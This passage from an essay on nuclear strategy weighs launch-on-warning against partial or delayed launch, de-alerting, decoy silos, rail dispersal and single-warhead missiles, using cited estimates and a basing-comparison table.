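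They then estimated that if the president launched all 400 missiles on warning, about 300 would go to Russia's silos and its missile, bomber and submarine bases, leaving 100 for other targets. If the president rode out an all-out attack, those silos and bases would no longer be worth hitting, and the 102 surviving missiles could cover the other targets. By their reckoning, launching promptly gains almost nothing.

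The defenders' best reply is that Russia would have little reason to use every missile on American silos. If it held some back, many of its bases would still be worth attacking, and a president who had waited would have fewer weapons to use against them. The survival rates are also much higher than the 4 per cent in the earlier model of an AI-assisted attack, so more accurate warheads could undermine the conclusion. Montoya and Kemp answer that Washington could reinstate the policy if technology changed. That might be awkward, because the need might become obvious only in a crisis, when a faster posture would look most threatening.

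For the United States, keeping launch on warning in reserve still looks like a reasonable compromise, because its submarines allow it to wait. A state without survivable forces could announce the same policy, but its rival would have little reason to believe it.

### Launching part of the force, or launching later

A state could fire only some of its missiles on warning. If the alarm were false, fewer warheads would fall on the rival at first, but the rival would still see real missiles coming and would probably retaliate. A smaller salvo would probably not reduce the harm proportionately. Defenders of prompt launch can add that if the attack were real, any silo missile held back would probably be destroyed, so the state would lose most of the missiles it was trying to save.

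Keeping only part of the force ready to fire has a similar weakness. Podvig compared the American and Russian forces of 2005 with hypothetical forces of 500 alert warheads on each side. He found that the smaller forces would be no less vulnerable to a first strike, and that fewer Russian missiles would survive one. Both countries would have the same reason to launch promptly.

Leaders could instead give the order on warning but make it take effect only after nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack. The Soviet Perimeter system worked on a related principle and, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, detected explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. A false alarm would do much less harm, because sunlight on clouds or a faulty chip cannot cause a nuclear explosion. Detecting explosions would therefore provide a check that shares almost no faults with the satellites and radars.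 Leaders would still have only a few minutes to decide, but a mistaken order would not necessarily start a war.

Delayed retaliation is the most attractive intermediate choice for a state whose weapons can survive an attack. Defenders of prompt launch can reply that delay does not protect missiles in silos. If two or three of China's silo missiles would survive a first strike, as one estimate suggests, most would be destroyed before a delayed order arrived. An accidental or terrorist explosion might also satisfy the condition for retaliation if communications had failed at the same time. Requiring several explosions and a final human decision would reduce that danger but take more time.

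### Lowering alert levels

De-alerting means changing nuclear forces so that nobody can launch them within minutes, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that the rapid-launch option brings no appreciable security benefit and significantly raises the risk of a mistaken, accidental or unauthorized attack. High readiness carries some risk even without a false warning. In January 1984, a faulty guidance computer made it appear that an American Minuteman missile was about to launch itself, and according to War on the Rocks, security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. An officer in charge later denied there had been any real danger.

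The strongest objection to de-alerting is that it could leave leaders with less time to decide in a crisis. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, explains that opponents of de-alerting often dislike launching on warning as a policy but want to keep the option because they think it deters aggression. They fear that leaders with de-alerted forces would have to take provocative steps earlier in a crisis than leaders whose forces were already on alert. If one country began putting warheads back on its missiles, the other would have to follow, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike.

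UNIDIR's *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a United Nations study, rejects this as Cold War thinking. It calls the reasoning behind high alert circular, with each side keeping forces on alert because the other does, and concludes that de-alerting can be feasible and stable. That is plausible if both sides need days to prepare and can watch each other doing it, but less plausible if one side could prepare in secret or if only one had lowered its alert.

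Podvig proposed to avoid the race by keeping the de-alerting secret. Each country would take its missiles off alert most of the time and bring them back at intervals, without showing which state they were in. An attacker could never know when it was safe to strike, and during a false alarm there would usually be no missiles ready to fire. Neither country would need a treaty or inspections. Barrett and colleagues modelled a simple version, in which forces are off alert half the time. The median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent a year if both countries did this, and to 0.7 per cent if only one did.

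In a crisis, though, governments would probably put everything back on alert. Barrett and colleagues found that about half the risk in their main model came from crises, so lowering alert levels only in calm times could remove at most the other half. Each country's alert level would also have to stay secret, because a rival that could detect it would know when to attack. Barrett's team therefore recommends testing the concealment continually. Satellites and AI good enough to find mobile launchers might also detect the routines of crews preparing missiles, so the policy would be risky for a state that already fears such surveillance.

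In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (New Paradigms Forum), Ford suggests breaking the stalemate by asking how much usable decision time leaders would gain from each possible measure, of which de-alerting is only one. This is probably the better question, since moving submarines away from an opponent's coast, for example, would give that opponent more time without making anyone's missiles slower to launch.

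### Decoys, dispersal and fewer warheads per missile

A state can also reduce its need for prompt launch by making its missiles less rewarding to attack. *The ICBM Basing Question* (Hobson, 1991) compared ways of doing this by the number of warheads an attacker would have to use for each warhead it destroyed. A ratio below 1 favours the attacker.

| Basing | Warheads spent per warhead destroyed |
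|---|---|
| Ten-warhead missile in an ordinary silo | 0.2 |
| Single-warhead missile in an ordinary silo | About 2 |
| Missiles hidden among several silos | 11 |
| Ten-warhead missiles on trains, caught in their garrisons | 0.04 |
| The same trains after four hours of dispersal | 2.9 |
| The same trains scattered at random over the rail network | 40 |

Putting one warhead on each missile is the simplest change. It makes a silo roughly ten times less rewarding to attack, and because the benefit doesn't depend on concealment, better surveillance cannot undo it. But the state must then either accept fewer warheads or build more missiles and silos.

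Trains are a good choice only if they are already dispersed. They need hours of strategic warning to leave their garrisons, and a submarine attack could arrive in 10 or 15 minutes. Hobson estimated that the value of even 40 scattered trains would fall to about 0.1 if the attacker could find individual trains, which AI-aided surveillance might make possible.

Empty silos work differently, because the attacker knows where every silo is but not which ones hold missiles. Hobson emphasised that this protection does not depend on anyone receiving a warning or acting on it. China may already have some of it. If about 100 of its 320 new silos hold missiles and the United States cannot tell which, an attack with two warheads per silo would use 640 warheads, more than six for each missile destroyed. If American intelligence could identify the loaded silos, the attack would need only about 200.

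Defenders of prompt launch can point out that a rival can overcome decoys by building more warheads or better sensors, whereas a missile that has already left its silo is safe from both. But if a rival sees through the decoys, the state can lose missiles only if the rival then chooses to attack, while a state that relies on warning could start a nuclear war over a false alarm when the rival had never decided to attack. Even imperfect decoys help, because each additional missile that leaders expect to survive makes it easier for them to wait when a warning is in doubt.
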